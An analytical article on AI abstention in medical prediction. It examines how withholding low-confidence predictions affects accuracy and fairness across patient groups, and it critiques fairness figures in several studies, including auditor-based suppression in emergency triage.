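- On the sentence pairs, it rose from 65% to 75% when the system withheld half of its predictions. The second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

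The results were similar when the researchers measured confidence by how much predictions varied between runs, as Lu and colleagues did for mammograms.

### Why the most confident predictions can be wrong

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which is the model's confidence with a plus sign if the prediction is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. On their scale, a prediction made with 90% confidence has a margin of +1.1 or −1.1. Abstention removes the cases with margins near zero. Accuracy on the cases still shown then depends on how many have large positive margins (confident and right) and how many have large negative margins (confident and wrong).

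In this invented example, each group has 100 patients:

| | Right / wrong before | Accuracy before | Right / wrong withheld | Right / wrong shown | Accuracy on shown cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 / 10 | 90% | 7 / 8 | 83 / 2 | 97.6% |
| Group B | 40 / 60 | 40% | 30 / 20 | 10 / 40 | 20% |

Most of the correct predictions for group B have low confidence, so the system withholds three quarters of them but only a third of the wrong ones. Accuracy on the remaining predictions for group B therefore falls, even though overall accuracy rises from 65% to 69%.

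The drop to 20% sounds worse than it is, because clinicians see 40 wrong predictions for group B instead of 60. The invented clinicians from earlier are right 70% of the time alone, 80% after correct advice and 55% after wrong advice. They would make 35 errors in group B with or without abstention, but only 30 with no AI. Abstention doesn't solve the problem for these patients, which is that the system shows any predictions for them at all.

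Whether accuracy rises or falls depends on the shape of the margins. Jones and colleagues prove a theorem about this, assuming that a group's margins are symmetric around their average and left-log-concave. Left-log-concave means that, moving in equal steps from the far left up to the average, the running total of cases grows by a smaller percentage at each step. A bell curve meets both assumptions, as does an equal mixture of two bell curves with the same spread, but some shapes with very long tails do not.

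Under these assumptions, the group's accuracy before any abstention settles the direction. If it is at least 50%, accuracy on shown cases never falls as the threshold rises. If it is below 50%, accuracy never rises. This is because the threshold cuts equally far into both sides, and the side with fewer cases loses a larger proportion of them. These are the results for bell-shaped margins with a standard deviation of 1:

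| Accuracy with everything shown | Withholding below 73% confidence | Withholding below 88% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 98% |
| 60% | 64% | 68% |
| 40% | 36% | 32% |

The result for groups above 50% still holds if the margins are skewed to the right, and the result for groups below 50% if they are skewed to the left. But the theorem does not cover a group above 50% whose margins are skewed to the left, with a long tail of confident errors. The worst group in the X-ray experiment was like this, and its accuracy first rose and then fell as abstention increased. Accuracy above 50% therefore does not guarantee that abstention will help.

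### Gaining less than other groups

Abstention can raise a group's accuracy and still leave that group further behind the others. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compared the real system with a neutral baseline. The baseline keeps as many right and wrong predictions as the real system does, but picks them at random from all of the model's right and wrong predictions, regardless of group. They didn't use purely random withholding because it would leave every group's accuracy roughly unchanged.

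In the example of groups A and B, the system keeps 93 of the 130 right predictions (72%) and 42 of the 70 wrong ones (60%). If it kept those same proportions in each group, accuracy would be about 91% in group A and 44% in group B, a small gain for both. Its actual accuracy is 97.6% in group A and 20% in group B. In the experiments, the real systems were also substantially less accurate for the worst group than they would have been if they had kept the same proportions in every group.

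Doing better than this comparison is hard. Jones and colleagues prove that a system can match it at every threshold only if the worst group has a much higher share of its cases right around zero confidence than the other groups do. If the model is wrong 40% of the time in that group and 10% of the time in the others, the share must be at least four times as high. With the bell curves in the table above, it is only about 2.2 times as high. The group that starts at 60% accuracy therefore stays about 30 points behind the group that starts at 90%, and its error rate rises from four times the other group's to about 17 times.

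They also prove that if two groups have bell-shaped margins with the same spread, the group with the lower average margin never does better than under the neutral comparison. The X-ray margins looked roughly like this, and something similar may be common in medicine. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compares 133 disease classifiers and attributes the differences between groups more to the decision threshold that all groups share than to how well the models rank patients. If one group's risk scores are generally too high for the shared threshold, its healthy patients will have lower margins, and abstention would probably help them less than it helps healthy patients in other groups.

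### Predicting a number

The same thing can happen when a model predicts a quantity. In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, Abhin Shah, Yuheng Bu and colleagues used data on 662 women and 338 men to predict annual medical expenses from age, body mass index, number of children and similar information. The model also estimated the variance of each patient's expenses, a measure of how far the true figure was likely to be from the prediction. The system withheld the predictions with the highest variance. As it withheld more predictions, the average squared error fell for women and rose for men.

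This is weak evidence about men's medical expenses, because the test set had about 200 people, probably around 70 of them men. When the researchers used a second type of model, the error rose for both sexes, so the variance estimates may have been poor. On a larger dataset about crime in US communities, the error tended to fall in both groups they compared.

The mechanism is clearer in an example Shah and colleagues invented. As one input increases, outcomes get harder to predict for the majority, who make up 90% of people, and easier to predict for the minority. A model with one variance estimate for everyone mostly learns the majority's pattern, so it withholds the most accurate predictions for the minority and shows the least accurate ones. In the most extreme case, the formulas imply that the estimated variance for someone in the minority is a tenth of the true value. When Shah and colleagues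 left this input out of the variance estimate, abstention reduced the error in both groups, although the overall error was slightly higher than with the input included.

### Does this happen in medical models?

In the closest recent replication, *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested models that predict 25 conditions from intensive-care patients' records and chest X-rays. They measured the chance that a model gives a patient with the condition a higher risk than a patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One of the main models scored 0.739 when it showed every prediction. Abstention is supposed to raise the score, but the model averaged only 0.705 over a range of abstention thresholds. The problem was worst for conditions that few patients had.

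Lechuga López and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration for patients who have the condition. By their measure, the calibration error averaged 49 points for these patients, 9 for patients without the condition and 2 overall. But even a perfectly calibrated model can score badly on this measure. If 10% of patients have a condition that is hard to detect, such a model will give most of them a risk far below 100%, and the difference counts as error.

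There may be a simpler explanation. When a condition is rare, few patients have a predicted risk above 50%, so the risks closest to 50% are mostly the highest ones. A confidence threshold withholds these predictions first. The sick patients whose predictions are still shown are those the model rated as low risk, so the system shows a confident "no" for them. If a model misses most patients with a condition, its accuracy for them is below 50%, and the theorem predicts that abstention will lower it further.

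Such groups can be hard to spot. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a search for patient groups that the usual labels, such as age and sex, do not reveal. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the groups it found, so the model was right more often than not in all of them. But sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98%, which means that in the worst group the model missed nine out of ten patients who had the disease. The group's overall accuracy would not reveal this problem, and a confidence threshold could well make it worse among the cases where clinicians are shown a prediction.

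Abstention can also narrow the gap. Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, trained a model to sort about 25,000 images of skin lesions into eight types. Its accuracy differed between people under 60 and people of 60 or over. As the researchers removed uncertain predictions, accuracy rose in both groups and the gap narrowed. The model made more mistakes in one group, but it was usually less certain about them, as abstention requires. The researchers report similar results by sex. When they predicted two cognitive scores for patients in an Alzheimer's study, the gap between age groups narrowed for one score but not for the other.

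The effect of abstention on gaps between groups also depends on how uncertainty is measured. In the mammography study, Lu and colleagues found the smallest gaps between racial groups and between scanners when they withheld the predictions that varied most between runs.

Abstention seems most likely to reduce accuracy for patients who have a disease but lack the signs a model relies on. It is less likely to reduce accuracy for a whole age, sex or ethnic group, because a useful model is normally right about most people in each. The more likely problem is that it helps some of these groups less than others.

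### Training for similar accuracy first

Because the gap before abstention largely determines what happens after it, Jones and colleagues tried to reduce that gap during training with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Standard training minimizes the average error, while group DRO minimizes the error of the group with the highest error. Developers need to know each patient's group during training, but not when the model is in use.

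Group DRO removed much of the harm. The worst group's accuracy improved consistently as coverage fell, and about as fast as under the neutral comparison, although small gaps remained for the birds and the chest X-rays. The worst group's margins also became much more like those of the other groups. Group DRO doesn't guarantee this, because it is designed only to make errors similar before abstention, and two groups with equal accuracy can still have very different margins.

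Medical results are less consistent. On the skin images, Mehta and colleagues found that with group DRO, the gap in overall accuracy widened slightly as they withheld more predictions, and so did the gap for rare diagnoses such as dermatofibroma, a harmless skin growth. In the Alzheimer's study, group DRO gave the lowest errors of the methods they tried, and the gap narrowed as they withheld more predictions. Training on equal numbers of patients from each group gave a smaller gap on the skin images before they withheld any predictions, but it lowered accuracy for both groups, and the gap grew as they withheld more. A developer who checked fairness only with every prediction shown would have thought this model was the better one.

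Lechuga López and colleagues gave rare conditions more weight in training. The average score with abstention rose from 0.705 to 0.764, but the gains varied widely between conditions and were rarely statistically significant.

Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) point out in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* that group DRO can also reduce overall performance. Their alternative trains a separate predictor for each patient group and another model that determines how to combine them, so it also needs group labels for training. Neither method can directly protect a group that nobody has identified.

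### When abstention helps every group

Abstention raises accuracy in every group if the model's confidence is calibrated within each one, because the withheld predictions are then always less accurate than the shown ones. *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this for models that satisfy sufficiency, which means that once the model has summarized a patient's data, the patient's group gives no further information about the outcome.

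For numerical predictions, Shah and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough. The condition is that, among patients with the same summary, outcomes have the same average and variance in every group. Their invented example doesn't meet it because the variance differs between the majority and the minority.

The accuracy gap between groups can grow even if abstention helps every group. Suppose a system withholds predictions below 75% confidence, and its confidence is accurate for everyone. In one group, half of the predictions have 99% confidence and half have 61%. In another, half have 80% and half have 70%. Abstention raises the accuracy of the predictions shown from 80% to 99% in the first group and from 75% to 80% in the second, so the gap grows from 5 points to 19. A hospital that looked only at the gap would think the system had become less fair, although the predictions shown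 are more accurate in both groups and their stated confidence is still accurate.

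## Can fairness figures improve while patients are no better off?

A gap between groups can also shrink when patients are no better off. If the model misses a patient's condition and the system withholds that prediction, the figures on shown cases leave that patient out, whether or not clinicians then find the condition.

### One gap, three outcomes

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 patients with a disease. A model finds 90 of them in group A and 70 in group B, so its false negative rates are 10% and 30%, a gap of 20 points. The system then abstains on 10 of these patients in group A and 40 in group B:

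| | Found / missed before | Found / missed among withheld | Found / missed among shown | False negative rate on shown cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 / 10 | 5 / 5 | 85 / 5 | 5 of 90 = 5.6% |
| Group B | 70 / 30 | 15 / 25 | 55 / 5 | 5 of 60 = 8.3% |

The gap is now 2.8 points. The system targeted its abstentions well, withholding half of the model's misses in group A and five sixths in group B. Someone who saw only the last column would think the model now serves the two groups almost equally.

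But 50 sick patients have dropped out of the calculation, and 40 of them are in group B. To count everyone, assume that clinicians follow every prediction they see. They then miss five of the shown patients in each group, plus some of the withheld ones:

| Share of withheld patients that clinicians find | Missed in group A | Missed in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention, all predictions followed | 10 | 30 | 20 points |
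| 90% in both groups | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 3 points |
| 60% in both groups | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 + 16 = 21 | 12 points |
| 60% in A, 40% in B | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 + 24 = 29 | 20 points |

The gap on shown cases is 2.8 points in all three rows with abstention. In the first of these rows, the gap among all patients is about the same size. In the last, abstention means one fewer missed patient in each group, and the gap among all patients is unchanged. Group B could even end up worse off. The model would have found 15 of the 40 group B patients whose predictions were withheld, so if clinicians find only 12 of them, 33 patients in the group are missed instead of 30.

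Because clinicians miss five shown patients in each group, the gap for everyone depends entirely on the withheld patients. If clinicians miss a share *a* of them in group A and *b* in group B, the gap in percentage points is

40*b* − 10*a*.

In principle, the gap can be anywhere from 10 points in group B's favour to 40 points in group A's. If clinicians are equally good with both groups, the gap is 30 points multiplied by the share of cases they miss, and any weakness in their unaided decisions hurts group B four times as much as group A.

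The gap also depends on how clinicians react to the abstention itself. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians missed 31% of needed treatments when they worked without AI and 42% after an abstention. In this example, those rates would produce gaps of 9.3 and 12.6 points, so a simulation that used the clinicians' error rate without AI would make the system look fairer than it is.

Sometimes nobody learns what happened to the patients whose predictions were withheld. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a similar case, where an institution learns the outcome only for the people it accepts. A disparity calculated from those people does not account for disparity among the people it rejects. The paper uses a second model to estimate the missing outcomes, but that model's errors can also distort the fairness figure. A hospital would have the same problem if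 clinicians sent some patients with withheld predictions home without a test that could reveal the disease.

### The case that abstention improves fairness

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, make a serious case for abstention on grounds of fairness. Like Lockfisch and colleagues, they object to predictions that depend on chance during training, here on which examples were in the training data. If one group gets more of these predictions, it is treated worse even when average error rates are equal. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, argue that if hiring predictions are more arbitrary for a protected group, this could count as discrimination under Canadian law.

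To detect such predictions, Cooper and colleagues trained 101 models on random resamples of the same data. They then calculated the chance that two of the models agree about a person. If *m* of *n* models predict "yes" and the other *n* − *m* predict "no", this chance is

1 − 2*m*(*n* − *m*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

The score is about 0.5 when the models split evenly and 1 when they all agree. The system abstains when the score is below 0.75, so at least 87 of the 101 models must agree before anyone sees a prediction.

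Cooper and colleagues tested this on data about income, reoffending, credit and mortgages, none of it medical. They report that nearly all the tasks were close to fair without any of the usual methods for making models fairer, partly because single models trained for the same task differed widely from one another in their error rates by group. A researcher who trains only a few models can therefore find a large disparity that is mostly due to chance in the sampling. This is a good reason to average many models before measuring fairness, whether or not the system abstains.

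The researchers calculate each group's error rates only on people in the test data who get a prediction, so the fairness measures leave out the withheld cases. They also report each group's abstention rate, which most clinical studies don't. For one dataset, they report that nearly 40% of the withheld predictions would have been wrong, compared with 8% of those shown. But they have no data on how well anyone else would decide the withheld cases.

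They argue that leaving more decisions about one group to some other process is better than giving that group less accurate and more arbitrary predictions. This is reasonable if the other process is better than those predictions. In the worked example, that is true for group B if clinicians find more than 37.5% of the patients whose predictions are withheld, and group B then benefits even if the gap stays large.

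### Did the gap really shrink?

One of the paper's main examples uses census records to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000. With a random forest model, withholding uncertain predictions reduced the reported gap in false negative rates between men and women from 6.3 to 4.1 percentage points. The system withheld predictions for 28.4% of men and 11.2% of women.

However, the paper's false negative rates must be shares of everyone in each group, because in its tables each group's false negative and false positive rates add up to its total error rate. The usual false negative rate would divide the number of missed high earners by the number of high earners, not by all men or all women. This matters because the tables imply that about 32% of the men and 11% of the women were high earners. A model can miss nearly half of the high-earning women and still have a low figure for women as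 a whole.

The usual rates can be worked out from the same tables, apart from small rounding errors:

| | High earners missed, all predictions shown | High earners missed, shown cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 37% | 29% |
| Women | 46% | 46% |

Women already did worse than men on this measure, and abstention widened the gap from about 10 points to 17, so the system became less fair by the standard of equal opportunity on the cases where it showed a prediction. Abstention helped high-earning men but made almost no difference to high-earning women.

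Abstention did not reliably narrow the gaps on the paper's own measures either. On mortgage applications in New York, the false negative figure fell from 10.1% to 3.3% for Hispanic or Latino applicants and from 9.4% to 2.2% for others, which widened the gap from 0.7 points to 1.1. On the reoffending data, random forests abstained on about 54% of both white and non-white defendants. The gap between the two groups rose from 0.9 points to 3.7 for false negatives, and from 13 points to 24 for the share of people predicted to reoffend.

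The paper shows that abstaining from unstable predictions removes many errors, and that fairness figures from single models are unreliable. It is much weaker evidence that abstention makes outcomes more equal. Ganesh and colleagues cite the study as showing that abstaining from highly uncertain predictions brings "a noticeable improvement in fairness", but they don't mention that the improvement excludes the people on whom the system abstained.

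Other work has found that withholding predictions can worsen the figures on shown cases, just as it can widen accuracy gaps. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), withholding a system's most uncertain predictions lowered the false negative rate for white men but raised it for the other groups. The researchers propose a fairer way to choose which predictions to withhold, but they consider human review of the withheld cases the most important part of their method.

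*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that confidence-based abstention falls disproportionately on small subgroups. It proposes abstaining only when there is enough evidence to reject both possible predictions for a subgroup. If 1,000 patients look alike in their records and half have a disease, neither "sick" nor "well" is a reasonable prediction for all of them, so the system would abstain. With only four such patients, there would be too little evidence to reject either prediction, so the system would still make one.

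This avoids penalizing a group just for being small. In medicine, though, it would withhold a reliable risk estimate of 50%, which is often high enough to justify treatment.

### Scores that reward not answering

A fairness score can also improve because abstentions count as fair answers. Rath (2026) studied this in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, testing small language models on a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, each with "unknown" as an option. Some questions give enough information to identify the right person, and the model should choose that person even if a stereotype points to someone else.

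Rath trained one of the models, SmolLM2, on answers written by a larger model. On questions where the right answer goes against the stereotype, its bias score then seemed to improve by 20 percentage points. But the share of these questions on which it chose a person fell from 99% to 60%, and among those where it did choose a person, the score improved by less than 5 points. Its accuracy also fell by a third.

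Suppose a model answers 99 of 100 questions and gives the stereotyped answer to 45. After training, it answers 60 and gives the stereotyped answer to 25. Stereotyped answers fall from 45% to 25% of all questions, but only from 45% to 42% of the questions answered. Most of the apparent gain comes from answering 39 fewer questions.

Rath also simulated the effect by changing a small share of the original model's answers to "unknown". The usual score then showed a false improvement in 99% of runs, compared with 12% for a score based only on the questions answered. Rath recommends reporting the second score together with the share of questions answered.

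This remedy resembles the practice that causes trouble in hospitals, where fairness figures leave out the withheld cases. But "unknown" was a wrong answer to these questions, and the usual score treated it as harmless. In hospitals, a case with a withheld prediction is neither a success nor a failure until a clinician has made a decision. In both settings, a score for the answered cases means little without the number left unanswered.

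### Higher accuracy with fewer abnormalities found

The endoscopy study described earlier, *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, shows how much reported accuracy can depend on coverage. A developer could keep only the most confident quarter of the predictions and raise the reported accuracy from 68% to 85% without improving the model.

Based on the percentages, about 2,470 of the 5,909 test images were abnormal. The model found about 1,140 of them when every prediction was kept, but about 320 when only its 1,477 most confident predictions were kept. About 1,945 abnormal images, or nearly four in five, went to experts along with most of the normal ones.

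Patients may well benefit from this arrangement. The experts would need to find only about 820 of those 1,945 abnormalities, or 42%, to match what the model found alone, and they would probably find far more. But this benefit would come from the experts, and the 85% doesn't measure it. The researchers say that figure is accuracy among the cases the model decided, and is not directly comparable with accuracy over all images.

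Images of some diseases were also more likely to be withheld than others. The model was most uncertain about mild ulcerative colitis, an inflammation of the bowel, and much more certain about polyps and severe inflammation of the oesophagus. If mild colitis were more common in one group of patients, a fairness figure based only on the shown images would leave out a larger share of that group's disease cases.

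### What to report

A useful report would start with how often the system abstains in each group, separately for patients with and without the disease. A single coverage figure is not enough because, as *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) points out, it is an average of the groups' coverages, weighted by their size. In the worked example, the system shows predictions for 75% of sick patients overall, but for 90% of those in group A and 60% of those in group B.

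The paper, which tests general image models, also proves that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if their confidence scores have the same distribution. Two groups can therefore have equal coverage at one threshold and unequal coverage at another, so a hospital that changes its threshold needs to measure each group's coverage again.

Separating patients by outcome can also change the comparison between groups. In the census data, the system withheld predictions for men two and a half times as often as for women. But the tables imply that it withheld predictions for about 41% of high earners of both sexes. The gap came from people with lower incomes, for whom it withheld predictions for about 23% of men and 7% of women. In a clinic, the equivalent split would be between sick and healthy patients, and withholding a prediction has very different consequences for each.

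Describing the withheld cases in clinical terms also helps. Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026), in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, recorded the tumour sizes in the withheld and shown scans. They compared their rule with withholding scans at random and with an ideal rule that always withheld the worst results first. They also set thresholds on one collection of scans and checked how many scans those thresholds withheld in another. A hospital could repeat these checks for each group of patients.

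The error rates on shown cases come next. Clinicians need these because they will see those predictions and may act on them. A prediction that passes the threshold may still be unsafe, and *Selective Prediction Intervals* warns against treating its system's abstention decisions as a certification of safety. The rates on shown cases should appear beside figures that include everyone.

Soccio, Di Napoli and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound*, report both kinds of figure for 300 women with masses in or near the ovaries. They tested ChatGPT, using GPT-5, on written descriptions of the ultrasound scans. They also tested the Simple Rules, an established checklist of features that suggest a benign or malignant mass. Neither method gave an answer for every patient:

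| | Simple Rules | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No answer, malignant masses | 51 of 155 (33%) | 14 of 155 (9%) |
| No answer, benign masses | 23 of 145 (16%) | 13 of 145 (9%) |
| Sensitivity, answered cases | 79.8% | 79.4% |
| Sensitivity, all cases | 53.5% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy, answered cases | 88% | 81% |
| Accuracy, all cases | 67% | 73% |

The Simple Rules are more accurate than ChatGPT on answered cases, but less accurate when unanswered cases are included. The two methods have almost the same sensitivity on answered cases, yet the Simple Rules identify 29 fewer of the 155 malignant masses. A comparison between two groups of patients could mislead in the same way, although this study does not report results by group.

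Soccio and colleagues count every missing answer as an error when they calculate the figures for all cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends this as a conservative approach, along with a table that lists positive, negative and indeterminate results separately. The table is more useful because it lets readers calculate the figures under their own assumptions.

*A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* gives some reason not to rely on the conservative figure alone. It reanalysed 26 studies of heart scans, in which some scans were unreadable, using a statistical model that accounted for the patients without results. The model's accuracy estimates were close to those from leaving these patients out, while counting them as errors gave lower estimates. Leaving patients out may be reasonable for estimating how accurate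 a readable scan is, but it is much harder to defend when a system withholds predictions because they are likely to be wrong.

Counting every abstention as an error also misdescribes care. In the worked example, it would give false negative rates of 15% and 45%, a gap of 30 points, although clinicians would find many of the patients whose predictions were withheld. In the ovarian study, an expert looking at the scans identified 93.5% of the malignant masses. If the expert did equally well on the 51 malignant masses that the Simple Rules left undecided, the rules and the expert together would find about 131 of the 155 malignant masses, or 84%. The real number could be lower, because the undecided masses may be harder to classify.

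The report therefore also needs to include the error rates for all patients in each group after the clinician has decided, compared with the rates when clinicians see every prediction and when they see none. For diseases that need prompt treatment, it should count missed treatments as well as missed diagnoses. These figures are the hardest to get because the hospital has to find out which patients were sick, including those it sent home.

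## Does withholding make the joint decisions of clinician and AI fairer?

Brown and colleagues used emergency-department records to simulate clinicians' final decisions and measured their fairness across all patients. Compared with showing every prediction, withholding uncertain ones led to better decisions when clinicians were better than the model and worse decisions when the model was better. The effect on fairness is much less clear, because several of the fairness results follow from how the simulation works.

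### Two hospitals, two decisions and two models

The records came from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville (about 60,000 visits) and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston (nearly 400,000). At triage, clinicians give each patient an urgency score from 1 (most urgent) to 5, and the model predicts whether the patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours, which happened to about 6% of patients. At discharge, clinicians decide whether to admit patients or send them home, and the model predicts whether they will return within 30 days.

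The researchers used a realistic model made of many small decision trees, and an artificial one that looks up the true outcome and reports it correctly 95% of the time. They also trained three auditors. Two predict whether the model is wrong, one using logistic regression and the other decision trees. The third predicts whether the model's uncertainty is high, meaning roughly in the upper half, so it may have hidden around half of the predictions.

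The researchers used rules to simulate how clinicians would respond to the AI, and no real clinician took part. The simulated clinicians changed a decision only if the AI predicted a worse outcome than they had predicted. They always accepted such a warning if the patient was elderly, took at least five medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or arrived with a severe complaint. For all other patients, they accepted it 20% of the time. If the auditor hid a prediction, the decision stayed as it was in the records.

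### When suppression helped and when it hurt

The main performance measure is the area under the ROC curve, which shows how well risk ratings separate patients who had the outcome from those who did not (0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect). The last column gives the range across the three auditors.

| | Model alone | Clinician alone | Every prediction shown | Some predictions suppressed |
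|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, realistic model, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, realistic model, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Triage, 95% model, Vanderbilt | 0.948 | 0.772 | 0.941 | 0.772–0.842 |
| Triage, 95% model, Boston | 0.951 | 0.804 | 0.939 | 0.804–0.889 |
| Discharge, realistic model, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, realistic model, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |
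| Discharge, 95% model, Vanderbilt | 0.950 | 0.906 | 0.970 | 0.906–0.926 |
| Discharge, 95% model, Boston | 0.950 | 0.927 | 0.971 | 0.927–0.945 |

In the six rows where the model is better than the clinician, showing every prediction works better than using any of the auditors. In the other two, showing every prediction lowers clinicians' scores to about the model's level, and withholding some predictions reverses most or all of that drop. With the best auditor at Vanderbilt, clinicians scored slightly higher than they did unaided. In Boston, none of the auditors matched the unaided clinician, so the best policy there was not to use the AI.

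Brown and colleagues conclude that suppression improves performance when the human outperforms the model. For Boston, this is true only compared with showing every prediction. In the abstract of the preprint, *Auditor Models to Suppress Poor AI Predictions Can Improve Human-AI Collaborative Performance*, they make the stronger claim that suppression also outperforms the human alone in such cases, but the published Boston figures contradict this.

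In six of the 24 combinations of hospital, decision, model and auditor, the joint decisions score the same as the unaided clinician's on all three of the paper's performance measures. The simplest explanation is that the auditor withheld every prediction that would have changed a decision. In five of those six combinations, the model was right 95% of the time.

At triage, an auditor that looks for likely errors will mostly find warnings, which are the only predictions the simulated clinicians act on. Of 1,000 Boston patients, about 65 die or need intensive care. The 95% model warns about 62 of them, but also about 5% of the other 935, which is 47 people. So 43% of its warnings are wrong, compared with less than 1% of its reassuring predictions. However, a false alarm at triage usually does much less harm than a missed emergency, so an auditor should take the harm of each error into account.

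### The fairness results

The fairness measure is the average gap in true and false positive rates described earlier. The researchers calculated it between white patients and everyone else, between patients under 50 and those 50 or over, and between men and everyone else, then added the three results.

Suppose the averages are 4 points for race, 14 for age and 2 for sex, a total of 20. If suppression cuts the age figure to 8 but raises the race figure to 8, the total falls to 18, and the system looks fairer even though the racial gap has doubled.

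| | Fairer on its own | Suppression compared with the unaided clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Triage, realistic model | Model in Boston, no clear difference at Vanderbilt | At least as fair with at least one auditor |
| Triage, 95% model | Model | At least as fair with at least one auditor |
| Discharge, realistic model | Clinician | Less fair with at least one auditor, or no clear difference |
| Discharge, 95% model | Model | At least as fair with at least one auditor |

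An auditor that hides every prediction is automatically "at least as fair as the clinician", so meeting that standard is weak evidence for suppression. Better evidence is that, with the realistic model, suppression was often fairer than showing every prediction. The auditor based on uncertainty was the fairest of the three in four of the eight scenarios, though the difference was statistically significant in only two.

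The p-values in the paper are extremely small, but they come from 30 repetitions on different splits of the same records, so they show that a difference is consistent from run to run. Even a very consistent difference can be too small to matter to patients.

### Results that were built in

The 95% model is fair by design. It gives the correct answer 95% of the time for everyone, so its true positive rate is about 95% and its false positive rate about 5% in every group. A real model with the same overall accuracy could do much worse for some patients.

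The rules for accepting advice also create a gap between age groups. Suppose there are 100 sick patients in an older group and 100 in a younger one. Clinicians alone find 60 in each group, and the AI warns about 20 of the 40 they would miss in each. If clinicians accept every warning about the older patients and 20% of those about the younger ones, they find 80 older and 64 younger patients, a gap of 16 points. If an auditor hides half of the warnings in each group, clinicians find 70 and 62, a gap of 8 points. Fairness improves by this measure, but clinicians find 12 fewer sick patients.

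False alarms would also fall, which is a benefit. But some of the fairness gained by suppressing uncertain predictions, compared with showing every prediction, could have come from the better-served group losing the most help.

The discharge results have a more serious problem. About half of the patients count as readmitted within 30 days, which is implausibly high. For a yes-or-no decision, the area under the ROC curve is

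(1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2.

The Boston clinicians' score of 0.927 fits a true positive rate of 85.4% and a false positive rate of zero. These rates also reproduce the other two performance scores in the paper, but a false positive rate of even 1% would not. The Vanderbilt scores fit a true positive rate of 81% and no false positives.

Every patient the clinicians admitted seems to have gone on to have the outcome. This is probably because the outcome includes being admitted at the first visit, so a decision to admit always counts as correct. If so, the Boston figures mean that clinicians admitted 43% of patients and that about 13% of those they sent home came back, which is much more believable.

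If this is right, much of the clinicians' lead over the realistic model at discharge is built in, and so is some of their fairness. With no false positives in any group, there is no gap in false positive rates, so half of the fairness measure starts at zero. Any AI warning that clinicians wrongly accept can only make that half worse.

That leaves triage with the realistic model as the most informative case. Suppression there raised the clinicians' score by 0.001 to 0.012 without making their decisions less fair. Showing every prediction would have raised the score more, and suppression lost at least half of that improvement at Vanderbilt and about four fifths or more in Boston.

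Brown and colleagues warn that an auditor could learn that a model does badly for some group and then hide most of that group's predictions, leaving the benefits of AI to everyone else. They write that this did not happen in their experiments, but their main results do not include how many predictions the auditors hid in each group. Their fairness measure covers the final decisions, which can look equally good for two groups even if one of them gets far fewer predictions.

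### Would real clinicians behave like this?

The researchers varied the 20% acceptance rate and got largely the same results. They did not test what happens if clinicians also accept predictions that put the risk below their own estimate. They left this out because clinicians are less likely to use such predictions and are often reluctant, partly for legal reasons, to dismiss a warning that a patient may be in danger.

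Evidence from a real triage system points the other way. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, analysed 170,723 visits to three US emergency departments before and after the departments introduced an AI that recommends an urgency level. The share of visits that nurses rated as low urgency rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, while the share in the two most urgent levels fell from about 27% to 25%. Other changes between the two periods could have contributed, and overall shares don't show how nurses responded to each recommendation. Still, nurses who accepted only warnings would probably not have rated more patients as low urgency.

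Wrong reassurance from an AI could lead a clinician to drop a correct suspicion. The simulation leaves out that harm, so it may underestimate how much harm suppression prevents. It also leaves out the benefits of correct reassurance, such as fewer unnecessary admissions, which suppression would take away.

The other assumption is that clinicians decide as usual when a prediction is hidden, but Jabbour and colleagues found that they may leave more patients untreated. Brown and colleagues suggest that if clinicians learn that the system hides predictions that are likely to be wrong, they may trust the remaining ones too much. If nobody updates the auditor, it will gradually miss more errors as patients and treatments change, and clinicians would be less suspicious of those errors than before.

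When a prediction is withheld, clinicians decide as usual, and their usual decisions may already differ unfairly by group. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025) compares emergency patients after adjusting for vital signs and diagnoses. Men were more likely than women to be triaged as urgent or admitted, and Black patients were more likely than White patients to wait a long time before admission. Whether withholding a prediction makes care less fair depends on whether the prediction would have reduced or increased such differences.

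### Suppression with real readings of knee scans

Brown and colleagues build on an earlier study of suppression that used clinicians' actual responses to an AI. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each checked 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with the AI and once without. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. In 8,000 readings, it corrected them 833 times and misled them 132 times. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that it had ever misled them.

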